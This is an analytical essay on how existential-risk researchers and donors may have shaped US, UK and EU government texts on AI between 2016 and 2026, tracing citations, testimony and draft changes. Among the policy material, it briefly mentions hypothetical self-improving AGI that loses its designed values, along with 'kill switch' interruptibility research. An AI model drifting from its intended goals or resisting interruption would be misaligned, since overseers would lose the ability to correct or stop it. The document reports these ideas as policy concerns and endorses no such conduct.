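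The planners' reference to the survey gives the names as "K. S.; R. Yampolsky", which drops Sotala's surname and misspells Yampolskiy's. An earlier footnote, to Yampolskiy's paper on safety engineering, has the same misspelling. Unlike the other three entries in its footnote, the survey's entry has a full date, 19 December 2014, in brackets after the names. Wikipedia's standard citation template prints dates this way, so someone may have copied the entry from a Wikipedia article and shortened the names badly.

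That would be slight evidence that Matheny didn't write the footnote, because someone who had worked at FHI would probably have known who Sotala was. But a chair can suggest a paper in conversation and leave the reference to an assistant.

The White House report, which a different body wrote without his help, also cites *Concrete Problems* and another paper that Sotala co-wrote.

### Jason Matheny

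In 2007 Matheny, an economist by training, published *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* in *Risk Analysis*. He argued that even a small reduction in the risk could be worth a great deal because so many future lives depend on it. He therefore held the existential-risk groups' central belief before he entered government.

According to a notice by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Matheny was a research associate there from 2009 to 2010. He then rose through the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds risky research for the American intelligence agencies, and became its director. *How to Predict the Future*, Statecraft's interview with him, dates his time as director to 2015–2018. In 2016, the year of the plan, he gave a talk called *Government Driven Science and Technology* at a San Francisco conference of effective altruists, who try to find the most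 useful ways of doing good and often give priority to existential risk. The biography published with the talk mentions both FHI and his work there on existential risk. His later official biographies mention only "Oxford University".

In an undated notice, FHI reported that he visited the institute as IARPA's director to discuss biosecurity, AI safety and policies for reducing existential risk, and that FHI "has been advising IARPA on issues related to existential risk for some time". This is a modest claim of impact, since FHI did not say that the advice had changed anything. The visit may also have taken place after the plan was finished. Still, the notice shows that the relationship continued while he was in office, which a past job alone would not show.

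### The case against crediting him

The plan had many authors. Lynne Parker, a robotics researcher then at the National Science Foundation, chaired the task force with Matheny. Its 11 other members came from bodies such as NASA, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The acknowledgements list another 17 people who "helped write, edit, and review the document", five of them from Parker's agency and none from Matheny's. The National Science and Technology Council's covering letter credits the task force as a whole.

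Michael Garris sat on the task force and co-chaired the subcommittee behind the White House report. According to his later slides, *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, the task force drafted the plan between June and September 2016, with input or approval from 16 agencies. Because Garris belonged to both groups, ideas could easily have passed between them without Matheny.

Many people seem to have written the text. Several agencies have a box describing one of their successes, such as NASA's software for predicting equipment failures and the DARPA project that led to Apple's Siri. The clearest sign of IARPA's involvement is a footnote, in a chapter on datasets, about its request for ideas on training data.

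The drafters also did not need an insider to find the literature. All the works in the safety footnote were public, including *Concrete Problems*, whose first author had spoken at the government's own safety workshop less than two weeks after the subcommittee ordered the plan. Bostrom's comment arrived during the drafting. A task-force member with no ties to any of the groups could have assembled the whole passage quickly.

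These objections weaken the claim that Matheny wrote the passage more than the claim that his presence helped. Other agencies could object to any sentence, and a demand for values that are "provably resistant to self-modification" must have looked odd to officials who were thinking about cancer scans and airport patrols. Such a sentence is more likely to survive when one of the chairs understands it and thinks it important. He may only have declined to cut it. He was probably involved in the passage, but the available evidence doesn't show how.

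### What the editors kept in 2019

The Trump administration revised the plan three years later, after Matheny had left IARPA, which makes the revision a useful check on whether the passage depended on him. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), from the National Science and Technology Council, still has the heading "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment" in the same place, at the end of the safety chapter.

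The editors read the headings carefully enough to change "AI-human interfaces" to "human-AI interfaces" and remove the hyphens from "accountability-by-design". They kept the heading on value alignment, although it fits awkwardly in a document whose covering letter is mostly about American leadership.

Still, the method of revision favoured existing text. Officials told Defense One (2019) that the broad focus of each area had stayed the same and that grey boxes held the updates. The new box in the safety chapter is about robust and trustworthy systems. The government had invited comments in September 2018 and received nearly 50. Michael Kratsios, the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, reported that nobody had asked to remove any of the seven strategies. But he was speaking of whole chapters, and the common themes that the editors list from the comments, such as fairness, datasets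 and the workforce, do not include long-term safety. The subsection probably survived because nobody had to make a decision to keep it.

The officials had also changed less than the administration had. Parker, a chair of the original task force, had moved to OSTP as assistant director for AI, where she could defend its work. In December 2018 she explained the coming revision, as Global Government Forum's *US national AI strategy rethink slated for spring 2019* (2018) reported. The 2019 text shows that the passage could outlast Matheny's time in government, but it gives little indication of whether anyone new believed in it.

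In 2022 the government invited comments on another revision of its AI research plan. *Recommendations to OSTP*, from CSET, a Georgetown University centre that Matheny had founded, urged caution about research that could lead to general-purpose AI. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) reaffirmed the existing strategies and added one on international collaboration.

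### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the president on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. Congress appointed Matheny as a member, according to a biography published by the U.S. Senate (2023).

By this time he was running the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which he had set up at Georgetown in January 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. He also kept his ties to Cambridge. While he was a commissioner, CSER invited him to give a public lecture on CSET's approach to AI and national security.

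The commission's final report, from March 2021, is more than 700 pages long and mainly about competition with China. The commissioners wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026 and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. One short passage on more capable machines describes "the mastery of more general AI capabilities along one or more dimensions" as a likely source of new applications, and sudden leaps as possible. Such advances might require new policies and new technical work "to assure that systems are aligned with goals and values". The commissioners recommended that the United States monitor progress and invest accordingly.

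At most, the commissioners adopted a diluted form of an idea from the alignment literature. Like that literature, the passage links greater generality to a greater need for alignment, but it uses the term more loosely, to include robustness and trustworthiness, which a buyer would want in any product. It does not mention extinction or the loss of human control. Its advice to watch for milestones had been government policy since 2016.

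Matheny had a motive and an opportunity to influence the commission's work, but so did other commissioners. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had co-written one of the articles in the 2016 plan's safety footnote. As president of the AI researchers' association, he had also set up its 2008–09 panel on long-term AI futures, which *Research Priorities* names as one of its inspirations. Andrew Moore had been dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon when it co-hosted the government's workshop on AI safety and control. Horvitz and three members of the commission's staff later published its guidance on responsible AI under their own names, so the public knows who wrote on that subject at least, and Matheny was not one of them.

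Outsiders could see more of this commission than of most drafting bodies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued it for its records, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that it had to hold its meetings in public. The commission released a draft of its final report in January 2021, but by then the staff had been writing for well over a year, so readers cannot tell from the draft who first proposed a sentence.

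CSET's influence is easier to trace on another subject, computer chips. The commission cited CSET's research on chips and recommended coordinating export controls on chip-making machinery with the Netherlands and Japan, an approach that CSET's analysts had worked out in detail. Governments may want an official or adviser with existential-risk ties for his other expertise.

### Global Trends 2040

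The National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the American intelligence agencies, publishes a forecast called *Global Trends* every four years. *Global Trends 2040*, released in the spring of 2021, has the most direct statement on existential risk in any of these documents. It warns that technological advances may increase the number of existential threats, and its examples of risks that people create are "runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons, or nuclear war". It describes such events as unlikely, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, and recommends planning for resilience.

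The council's definition is wider than the one used by Bostrom and his colleagues. It covers threats that "could damage life on a global scale", which would include disasters that humanity survived and recovered from. The council also uses none of the risks from AI in its five scenarios for 2040, the most catastrophic of which begins with a global food crisis.

The list of examples is much more distinctive. By 2021 hardly any security analysts worried about nanotechnology weapons, but existential-risk writers had discussed them regularly since Bostrom's 2002 article. In 2008 FHI asked participants at an Oxford conference to estimate the chances of various catastrophes by 2100, including superintelligent AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. A list of the same four dangers under the heading of existential risk very probably derives from FHI's work in some way.

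An analyst could have found the table from the 2008 survey on Wikipedia, where the article on global catastrophic risk had reproduced it for years. The council also described conversations with groups as different as high school students in Washington and business leaders in Asia.

Two personal connections are possible. Toby Ord of FHI says in his biography that he has advised the council, but not when or on what. His book *The Precipice* came out in March 2020, while work on the forecast was under way. Matheny's old agency and the council both belong to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, so he or his former staff could have known people who worked on the forecast. The encyclopedia explains the list at least as well as either connection does. The idea came from the existential-risk literature, but no evidence shows that anyone with ties to the groups brought it into the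 forecast.

### Donor-funded fellows

Matheny was a salaried official when he chaired the task force. Since then, critics have focused more on people whom foundations pay while they work in government. American law makes this fairly easy. Congressional offices accept fellows with outside stipends, and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some non-profits, which may keep paying their salaries. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Washington since 1973, and TechCongress has placed technologists there since 2016.

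In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a network of AI advisers through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon's fellows were working in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and in congressional offices that were writing AI legislation. Some critics, including Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the Biden White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, thought speculative dangers were drawing attention away from discrimination and other present harms. Others suspected that rules such as licences for powerful models would protect the leading companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, was married to the president of Anthropic, and the organisation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

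Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the fellows were lobbyists. Horizon describes itself as non-partisan and covers biosecurity and other technologies as well as AI. It argued, in essence, that fellows hold a range of opinions and take their instructions from the offices that host them. This is a fair description of how a fellowship formally works, but it does not fully answer the critics, because a funder can affect policy by choosing whom to train and place, without instructing anyone. However, the critics did not identify a sentence in a published law or strategy that a fellow had put there on a donor's behalf.

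Nearly all of this happened too late to have influenced the documents discussed here. Open Philanthropy opened applications for its own technology policy fellowship in 2021, and the first fellows started in 2022. Horizon, founded in 2022, took over the programme. None of the programme's fellows could have worked on the 2016 research plan, its 2019 revision, the commission's report or *Global Trends 2040*.

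President Biden signed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. Its main sponsors were Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters. The act requires the government to assess dangers including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and emerging technologies. It defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, which is narrower than Bostrom's definition because it covers only extinction. Fellows were in Washington while Congress was considering the act, but no public evidence connects any of them to its wording.

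An earlier dispute concerned a different donor, Eric Schmidt, a technology investor who was not part of the existential-risk groups. In March 2022 Politico reported that his philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly helped to pay the salaries of two OSTP employees, and that the office's lawyer had raised ethical concerns. OSTP and Schmidt Futures replied that the arrangements followed the rules and that the office had long relied on borrowed staff. The case shows that donor-funded staff worked in the White House science office before 2023, but it is not evidence that they worked on superintelligence or alignment.

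Matheny was back in government during that period. According to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), he led White House policy on technology and national security until July 2022, when he became head of the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had advised on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND confirmed that it had given advice and defended its independence from its funders. Matheny's connection to the order is far better documented than his connection to the two sentences on value alignment that a task force he co-chaired had published seven years earlier.

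## Did evidence given to British parliamentary committees change what they wrote?

British parliamentary committees leave a much better record than the American officials who drafted the 2016 research plan. A select committee is a group of MPs or peers who investigate a subject and report to Parliament. It publishes the evidence it receives and transcripts of its hearings, and footnotes in its report link many sentences to a numbered submission or question, so readers can often check how the committee used a witness's evidence. Three such committees heard from existential-risk groups between 2016 and 2021.

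The evidence affected the reports, mostly on subjects such as transparency, ethics bodies and risk management. When witnesses raised the prospect of machines at least as capable as people, the committees tended to leave it out, attribute it to somebody else or set it aside.

### From evidence to report

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee chose the subject of *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence for its AI policy. In March 2016 the committee called for written submissions on jobs, economic opportunities, research funding, and "social, legal and ethical issues". The call did not mention long-term risk, although the last topic could include it. The committee received 67 submissions and questioned 12 witnesses at two hearings, and three of its members visited Google DeepMind in London.

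Five of the ten members met on 13 September, with Tania Mathias as acting chair, and agreed all 99 paragraphs of the draft. The minutes record no amendments. All five had attended the hearing where a researcher from FHI gave evidence.

Most paragraphs in a committee report describe what witnesses said. The members mark their own conclusions and recommendations in different type and list them again at the end, and the government's reply focuses on that list. A witness can therefore appear on many pages without affecting the report's conclusions.

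### An FHI researcher before the MPs

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at FHI, testified on 24 May 2016, but MPs had raised the dangers of AI before he spoke (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016). The chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened the session by quoting Elon Musk's remark about "summoning the demon". She later cited an article in which Stephen Hawking and other scientists had called AI potentially the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Members also mentioned *Terminator* and *Star Trek*. Blackwood closed the first panel by offering to draw everyone back "from the apocalyptic abyss".

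Blackwood asked Cotton-Barratt how close general-purpose machines were. He said it was extremely hard to be confident, then cited surveys of AI researchers. The average expert gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of it in the 2020s. He suggested that people who choose to work in the field may be optimistic about it, but that they also know the technology better than outsiders.

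He told legislators that it was too early for a definitive answer to the long-term questions, and that "as legislators you should not be trying to create one". He advised them to write rules for current systems that would still work if the systems became much more capable. He also wanted more research into how people could check what a learning machine was going to do. He would have thought it too early for such work on most technologies, but he believed AI might transform society so drastically that it was worth designing ahead.

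Chris Green, an MP, introduced the term "value alignment" at the hearing when he asked how anyone would design "a value alignment in some way between the system and our moral codes". He may have found the phrase in a written submission or in the briefing that staff prepare for members before a hearing. The witness, Cotton-Barratt, replied that researchers were still drawing up agendas for the problem. At the end of the session he said that making machines act in line with human interests might be easy or hard, and that nobody should assume it would be easy.

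### What the MPs kept

The MPs discuss general AI in a single paragraph of their introduction. They say that it would be "akin to human intelligence", that nobody has yet developed it, and that people disagree about when it might arrive and whether it is possible. They then quote Hawking and his co-authors, who warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, "and potentially our worst mistake ever". The MPs neither endorse nor dispute this warning, and none of their eight conclusions and recommendations addresses it.

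The quotation came from a press article, not a submission. Hawking published the article in 2014 with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Frank Wilczek and Max Tegmark of FLI. The word "superintelligent" appears in the MPs' report only in a footnote giving the article's title. Another footnote cites written evidence from Huw Price of CSER, but only for the point that general AI did not yet exist. This submission is probably the British text that Price adapted for the White House that summer.

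The MPs also drew on two other sources connected with existential risk when they described AI as limited. They took the phrase "specialised tricks", their description of what AI could do at the time, from a lecture by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden at CSER. Their loose definition of AI as software that handles a single task came from Transpolitica, a transhumanist group.

The report describes FHI's research without naming FHI. Its "Safety and Control" section mentions that DeepMind and Oxford academics were developing a "kill switch", and cites a BBC News article. This was work on interruptibility, which Bostrom also recommended to the White House that July, and the Oxford researcher was Stuart Armstrong of FHI. The MPs also cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which the White House was quoting at about the same time.

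The clearest sign that Cotton-Barratt's testimony influenced the MPs' report is its praise for Britain. He had told them that a small but growing community was studying what much more powerful AI could do to society, and that the UK was "world-leading in this at the moment". He named FHI and CSER, among others, and added that Britain had "the intellectual leadership". The MPs quoted these phrases. Seven paragraphs later, in one of their own conclusions, they called the UK "world-leading when it comes to considering the implications of AI" and well placed to provide "global intellectual leadership". They used the same words in their summary.

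The MPs used Cotton-Barratt's words but applied them to a different subject. He was describing research on machines that might not exist for decades. Their conclusion follows a list of current issues, such as bias, privacy and accountability, and a reader who had not seen the transcript would have no reason to connect it with human-level AI.

| Point in the groups' evidence | What the MPs wrote | Grade |
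|---|---|---|
| Even odds of human-level AI by 2040–2050 | "Continuing debate" about the date, with no figures | No trace of the estimates |
| Aligning machines with human interests | Nothing under that name | No trace |
| More research on checking advanced systems | A need for methods of verification, but no request for money | Adopted idea at most, which other computer scientists shared |
| Transparent decisions | A place among the key ethical issues | Adopted idea, which Microsoft's witness shared |
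| A commission like Baroness Warnock's | A standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence | Adopted idea, which others shared |
| British leadership in studying very capable AI | British leadership in considering AI's implications | Copied wording, applied to a different subject |

### The commission that Oxford claimed

Like Cambridge with CSER, Oxford submitted an impact case study of FHI to the 2021 assessment of university research. The summary of the University of Oxford's *AI* begins with Nick Bostrom's work on the dangers of highly advanced AI, but the university claims only these parliamentary effects: a recommended AI commission, more funding for doctoral students, and a requirement that researchers consider misuse. It does not claim that anyone at FHI put a sentence about superintelligence into a parliamentary report.

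The university says that Cotton-Barratt's testimony "informed" the MPs' recommendation of a standing commission on AI. It dates the testimony to 24 March 2016, but the transcript gives the date as 24 May. The inquiry had opened only on 22 March, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*.

The date is a minor error, but the transcript also undermines the claim itself. Matt Warman, a Conservative MP, pointed out that the government was about to set up a council for data science ethics and asked whether AI needed its own. Cotton-Barratt thought that data science ethics might be about the right foundation for the time being, and that the question might need revisiting in a few years if AI became more sophisticated. His spoken evidence therefore gave the MPs a reason to wait.

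The written evidence supports the university better. FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project sent a joint submission that suggested a "Warnock-Style" commission. The philosopher Mary Warnock had led an inquiry into the ethics of in vitro fertilisation in the early 1980s, which helped bring about a British regulator. The MPs described this proposal shortly before recommending a commission of their own, so they clearly had it in mind.

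The MPs had also heard the idea of a commission from others. Future Advocacy, a campaign group, made the same comparison with Warnock in its submission. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist representing the Royal Society, praised her commission as a good model at the 24 May hearing, before Cotton-Barratt spoke. Nesta, an innovation foundation, had proposed a Machine Intelligence Commission in February 2016, a month before the inquiry opened. The MPs might well have recommended a commission without the groups' letter.

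Besides studying distant risks, the commission would set principles for developing and using AI and advise ministers on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". The last phrase could cover a machine that was becoming dangerously capable, but the MPs did not explain it.

At the time, the Future of Humanity Institute reported only that the MPs had cited evidence from experts, including Cotton-Barratt, and had acknowledged that AI could transform society. The Oxford Martin School (2016) reported that its academics had contributed evidence, and stressed the MPs' concern with transparency, bias and accountability. When the report came out, Mathias told the press that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars* (UKTN, 2016).

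The MPs wanted to base the commission at the Alan Turing Institute, which wrote to them about the plan nine days after the report was published. The government replied to the report in January 2017 and never set up the commission. In November 2017 it instead announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body that covered the use of data as well as AI.

### Bostrom before the Lords

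In June 2017 the House of Lords appointed a 13-member Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to consider the "economic, ethical and social implications" of AI. Bostrom, the best-known writer on superintelligence, gave evidence to the committee in person on 10 October, and FHI sent a written submission. The committee published its report, *AI in the UK*, on 16 April 2018.

In their summary, the peers dismissed superintelligence in one sentence, which The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) quotes in full. They had discussed "the prospects of superintelligent machines which far surpass our own cognitive abilities", but believed the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". They also defined artificial general intelligence early in their report, mainly to contrast it with the narrow systems they went on to discuss.

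The sentence in the summary of the peers' report mentions the matter only to set it aside, and it is harsher than anything the MPs wrote. The MPs had let Hawking's warning stand without comment, but the peers gave their own opinion, in the part of the report that most people read. The Entrepreneurs Network, a London think tank, objected that week. It asked sarcastically what sort of fantasist would fear superintelligent machines, and answered by naming Hawking, who had died a month earlier.

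Bostrom may still have influenced the wording, since the peers' phrase means much the same as the definition in his book. But by 2018 newspapers had been repeating versions of that definition for years. The peers would probably have felt obliged to mention superintelligence even without his testimony, since the press had made it the best-known fear about AI.

The committee's unanimity may also explain the result. Its chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, later told the House that the members had worked intensively for nine months and achieved "such a high degree of unanimity", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018). The members included a bishop, the sociologist Anthony Giddens and the science writer Matt Ridley, author of *The Rational Optimist*. They could agree on data, jobs and bias more easily than on the chance that a machine would end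 civilisation, so a report they could all sign had little room for a danger that some of them might think imaginary.

The fifth principle the peers proposed for a national AI code would forbid anyone to give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. It may owe more to the campaign against autonomous weapons than to the alignment literature. Campaigners had been asking for something similar since 2013, and the peers discussed such weapons at length.

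### More doctoral students and awareness of misuse

Oxford says the Lords report recommended more funding for PhD places in AI "following" Bostrom's testimony and FHI's submission. The order of events is correct, but it doesn't show that their evidence led to the recommendation. Five days after Bostrom testified, the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti published a review for the government that called for 200 more PhD places in AI. Universities and companies also wanted more trained researchers, so the peers hardly needed Bostrom or FHI to suggest it.

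The claim about misuse is more plausible, though Oxford gives the wrong reason for it. The peers recommended that universities and research councils fund AI researchers only if their applications showed awareness of how the work might be misused. Oxford again credits Bostrom's testimony and FHI's evidence. It lists the *Malicious Use* report of February 2018 among the research behind the case study, but does not connect it with this recommendation.

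*Malicious Use* had urged researchers to consider possible misuse when they chose what to work on, and the peers cited the report less than two months after it appeared. A rule about grant applications is a natural way to put this advice into practice. The grade is "adopted idea". The idea probably came from the published report, which the drafters read late in their work, rather than from the hearing.

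The university offers no confirmation from anyone in Parliament. It supports these claims with the committees' own reports, which show what the members recommended but not who persuaded them. The university knew it could ask for this kind of evidence, because it obtained an email from Open Philanthropy for another claim, about charitable funding. A clerk or committee member might have declined to provide confirmation, because a committee's conclusions belong to all its members.

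Oxford makes one more parliamentary claim, about the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, an informal body of MPs and peers that is not a select committee. In October 2017 the group quoted Allan Dafoe's opinion that AI was both a national and an international issue, just before recommending a closer look at other countries' AI policies. But the university's staff table lists Dafoe as joining in September 2018, almost a year later.

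The UK government replied to the peers on 28 June in *AI in the UK* (2018). The peers had made no recommendation about superintelligence for ministers to accept or refuse. Peers returned to AI in 2020, and the government replied in the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which covers data trusts, job losses, ethical standards and the coordination of AI policy between departments. Ministers reported 1,000 more PhDs at 16 training centres, though they linked this to advice from their AI Council. They mentioned neither general AI nor existential risk in either reply, and the peers' questions had given them no reason to.

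### A committee on extreme risks

The best opportunity for the existential-risk groups was an inquiry into national hazards rather than AI. In autumn 2020 the Lords appointed a committee to examine how the government assesses and plans for such hazards. Martin Rees, who had co-founded CSER and sits in the House as Lord Rees of Ludlow, had proposed the subject with support from the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. He and Clement-Jones both joined the committee.

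A committee member can suggest questions and witnesses and can object to any paragraph of the draft report. Cotton-Barratt and Bostrom, as witnesses, could only answer the members' questions. Rees's seat therefore gave him more influence than testimony would have. It also makes the effect of the testimony harder to isolate, because CSER's arguments could reach the draft through Rees, its co-founder, as well as through its submission.

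One of the committee's questions asked what witnesses understood by the term "extreme risk". CSER's response, *Written evidence (RSK0063)* by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, began with the centre's own approach to classifying extreme risks, including global catastrophic and existential ones. The groups liked to use the term "extreme risk", but their submissions did not bring it into the inquiry, because the peers had already used it in their call for evidence.

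Simon Beard of CSER also appeared as a witness before the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, in a session on the risks of technology. The other witnesses were Caroline Gorski, John Thornhill and Stephen Cave, who ran a Cambridge centre for research on the future of intelligence. CSER could argue there that technology might cause a catastrophe, but the discussion covered technology as a whole.

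Toby Ord of FHI sent evidence that was easier for a committee to use. His paper, *Three lines of defence*, had a one-page summary, listed the committee's questions that it answered, and kept the supporting evidence in two annexes. It proposed a structure for managing extreme risks that Ord called "industry best practice". In the standard version of this model, the managers who run an activity are the first line of defence, a central risk team that checks their work is the second, and independent auditors who check both are the third. *Future Proof*, the groups' joint report of 2021, also called for a chief risk officer in government.

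In December 2021 the peers published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. Their main proposal was an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer. They also wanted the government to publish more of its secret risk assessment and to look further ahead. These proposals covered every kind of hazard, from floods to pandemics, and an official could adopt them all without having an opinion on AI.

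The peers recommended a chief risk officer within months of Ord and his colleagues asking for one, so the idea counts as adopted. But banks and insurers had employed chief risk officers since the 1990s, and several peers had experience of business or of running departments, so they may have got the idea elsewhere. Ministers did not create the post, but in December 2022 they announced a Head of Resilience in the Cabinet Office, a similar but narrower role.

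### What a witness could change

In the three inquiries, witnesses seem to have had most effect when they offered something the committee could use immediately. The commission had a respected British precedent, and chief risk officer was already a familiar post in business. The remark about world leadership let the MPs encourage the government while criticising its lack of a strategy. But an estimate that human-level AI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the 2020s did not suggest an obvious next step, and it would have invited the *Terminator* comparisons that the MPs were already making.

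The witnesses had also asked for very little on this subject. Cotton-Barratt told the MPs not to settle the long-term questions, much as MIRI advised the White House against broad regulation two months later. He wanted the government to pay for research, which the MPs did not recommend. He did not ask for a ban, a licence or a law on superintelligence, so the MPs did not reject one.

Witnesses could not control how members used their evidence. The peers who wrote that superintelligence was out of proportion to the real risks had heard from Bostrom, so they could say they had considered the matter. For a group that wants the government to take an unusual danger seriously, such a sentence may be worse than no mention of the danger, since officials can later quote it as the settled view of a committee that heard the experts. Another Lords committee wrote something similar about language models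 in 2024, concluding that concerns about existential risk "should not distract policymakers from immediate priorities", according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*.

Yet the groups' comparison with Warnock later returned to Parliament in a form closer to the one they intended. In a Lords debate in January 2026, a speaker cited Warnock's committee as a precedent for superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Warnock had proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days, and the speaker argued that legislators should again settle the moral question before the technology arrived. The speaker may not have taken the comparison from FHI or CSER, since Jennings and Future Advocacy had also used it in 2016 and many people in British politics know Warnock's work.

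## What did experts and consultations change in the European Union's AI texts?

Twice, European Union institutions published both the draft and final versions of a text on AI that raised the prospect of machines surpassing people, and both times the final version was milder. Readers can rarely make such a comparison for British select committees, which publish their evidence but seldom a first draft.

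The first case began in the European Parliament in May 2016, when Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist, drafted a report for the Legal Affairs Committee asking for EU laws on robots. In a recital, one of the lettered reasons that open a resolution, she wrote that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare, this could threaten humanity's control over its own creation, its hold on its own destiny and "the survival of the species". The White House drafters paired destiny with extinction in much the same way that October, so both may have drawn on the same press coverage. Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017, by 396 votes to 123. By then members had kept the claim that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity, but changed the timing to "in the long-term" and removed the warning about what might follow. This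 change is graded as softening. Neither version points to a particular existential-risk group as its source.

### The disputed page

The second case involved outside experts and a public consultation. In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. It asked them for ethics guidelines, then for recommendations on policy and investment. The members included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER and FLI, and Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher of mind at the University of Mainz who represented the European University Association.

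The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) came out on 18 December. The members stressed that the text was their own, not the Commission's official position, and that nobody would have to follow it. The consultation on the draft closed on 1 February 2019 with over 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), the web page accompanying the draft. The members had little time to read the comments because they planned to agree on the first two of their three chapters, at least in principle, two weeks after the deadline.

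The first chapter derives ethical principles from the fundamental rights in the EU treaties, then lists five "critical concerns". Four are about things people could already do or were trying to do: identifying people without their consent, passing machines off as humans, scoring citizens and building autonomous weapons. The fifth is headed "Potential longer-term concerns".

The members write there that all current AI works only in particular domains and that any concern about the distant future is speculative. They argue that some of these scenarios may be very unlikely but could do very great harm, so it is worth keeping them in mind and spending money to reduce the uncertainty about them.

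They give three examples, each with a footnote:

- Artificial consciousness would mean AI systems with subjective experience. It might create large amounts of suffering in machines, and some machines might need rights.
- Artificial moral agents would reach moral judgments of their own and act on them, which could make it hard to hold humans responsible.
- "Unsupervised Recursively Self-Improving Artificial General Intelligence" would be an AGI able to build a more powerful successor. Its designers might carefully give it human values and still see it lose them, because nothing would guarantee that goals survive the process.

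The third example expresses the same worry as the American research plan of 2016. The Europeans used the groups' terms for it, including "value alignment".

According to a note above it, the passage had "proven to be highly controversial" among the members, who had not agreed on how much concern the three examples should raise. They asked the public for specific comments on this point.

### Where the draft's vocabulary came from

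Much of the passage fits Metzinger's published work. In *Should We Fear Artificial Intelligence?*, a collection of essays published by the European Parliament's research service in March 2018, he called for a ban on research that risked creating conscious machines, because they might suffer. Few other writers on AI policy put machine suffering first. Another footnote in the draft's list of concerns cites an article he co-wrote on virtual reality. He later told journalists that he and others in the group had raised the long-term dangers, so this is a rare case in which a participant confirms that the idea entered the draft through a member of the group.

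The footnote on AGI has more mixed origins. The Parliament's collection also included essays by Miles Brundage, then at FHI, and Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg who writes about existential risk, so Metzinger had easy access to the groups' arguments. The footnote resembles work on self-modifying machines by MIRI, which Tallinn had helped to fund. Tallinn could have suggested the wording, but no public account describes what he did in the group. On the day the final guidelines appeared, CSER announced that Tallinn, its co-founder, had been one of the 52 experts, but it did not attribute any of the text to him.

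FLI's ideas reached the drafters by a second route, which is well documented. The members took their five ethical principles from AI4People, a project led by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi. His team had drawn on six earlier sets of principles, including FLI's 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, which have separate items on superintelligence, self-improving systems and planning for existential risks. AI4People merged the six sets into beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability, and the draft's account of these five principles mentioned none of the three Asilomar subjects.

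### What the April text kept

The final version appeared on 8 April as the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). It still has a passage headed "Potential longer-term concerns", but the members had shortened it, moved it and rewritten most of it.

| Feature | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | End of the chapter on ethical purpose, pages 12–13 | Among examples that follow the three main chapters, page 35 |
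| Length | About 200 words, with 300 more in four footnotes | About 80 words, with 60 more in two footnotes |
| AGI | In the body, with a footnote on how it could lose human values | Named once, in a footnote |
| Artificial consciousness, moral agents | In the body, with a footnote on each | Named once, in the same footnote |
| Superintelligence, transformative AI | Absent | Named once, in the same footnote |
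| Value alignment | In the footnote on AGI | Absent from the passage |
| Likelihood | "Very low", in "the very distant future" | Uncertain |
| What to do | Invest resources in reducing the uncertainty | "Regular assessments of these topics" |
| Disagreement | In a note at the top, with no indication of numbers | In a footnote, as "some" against "many others" |

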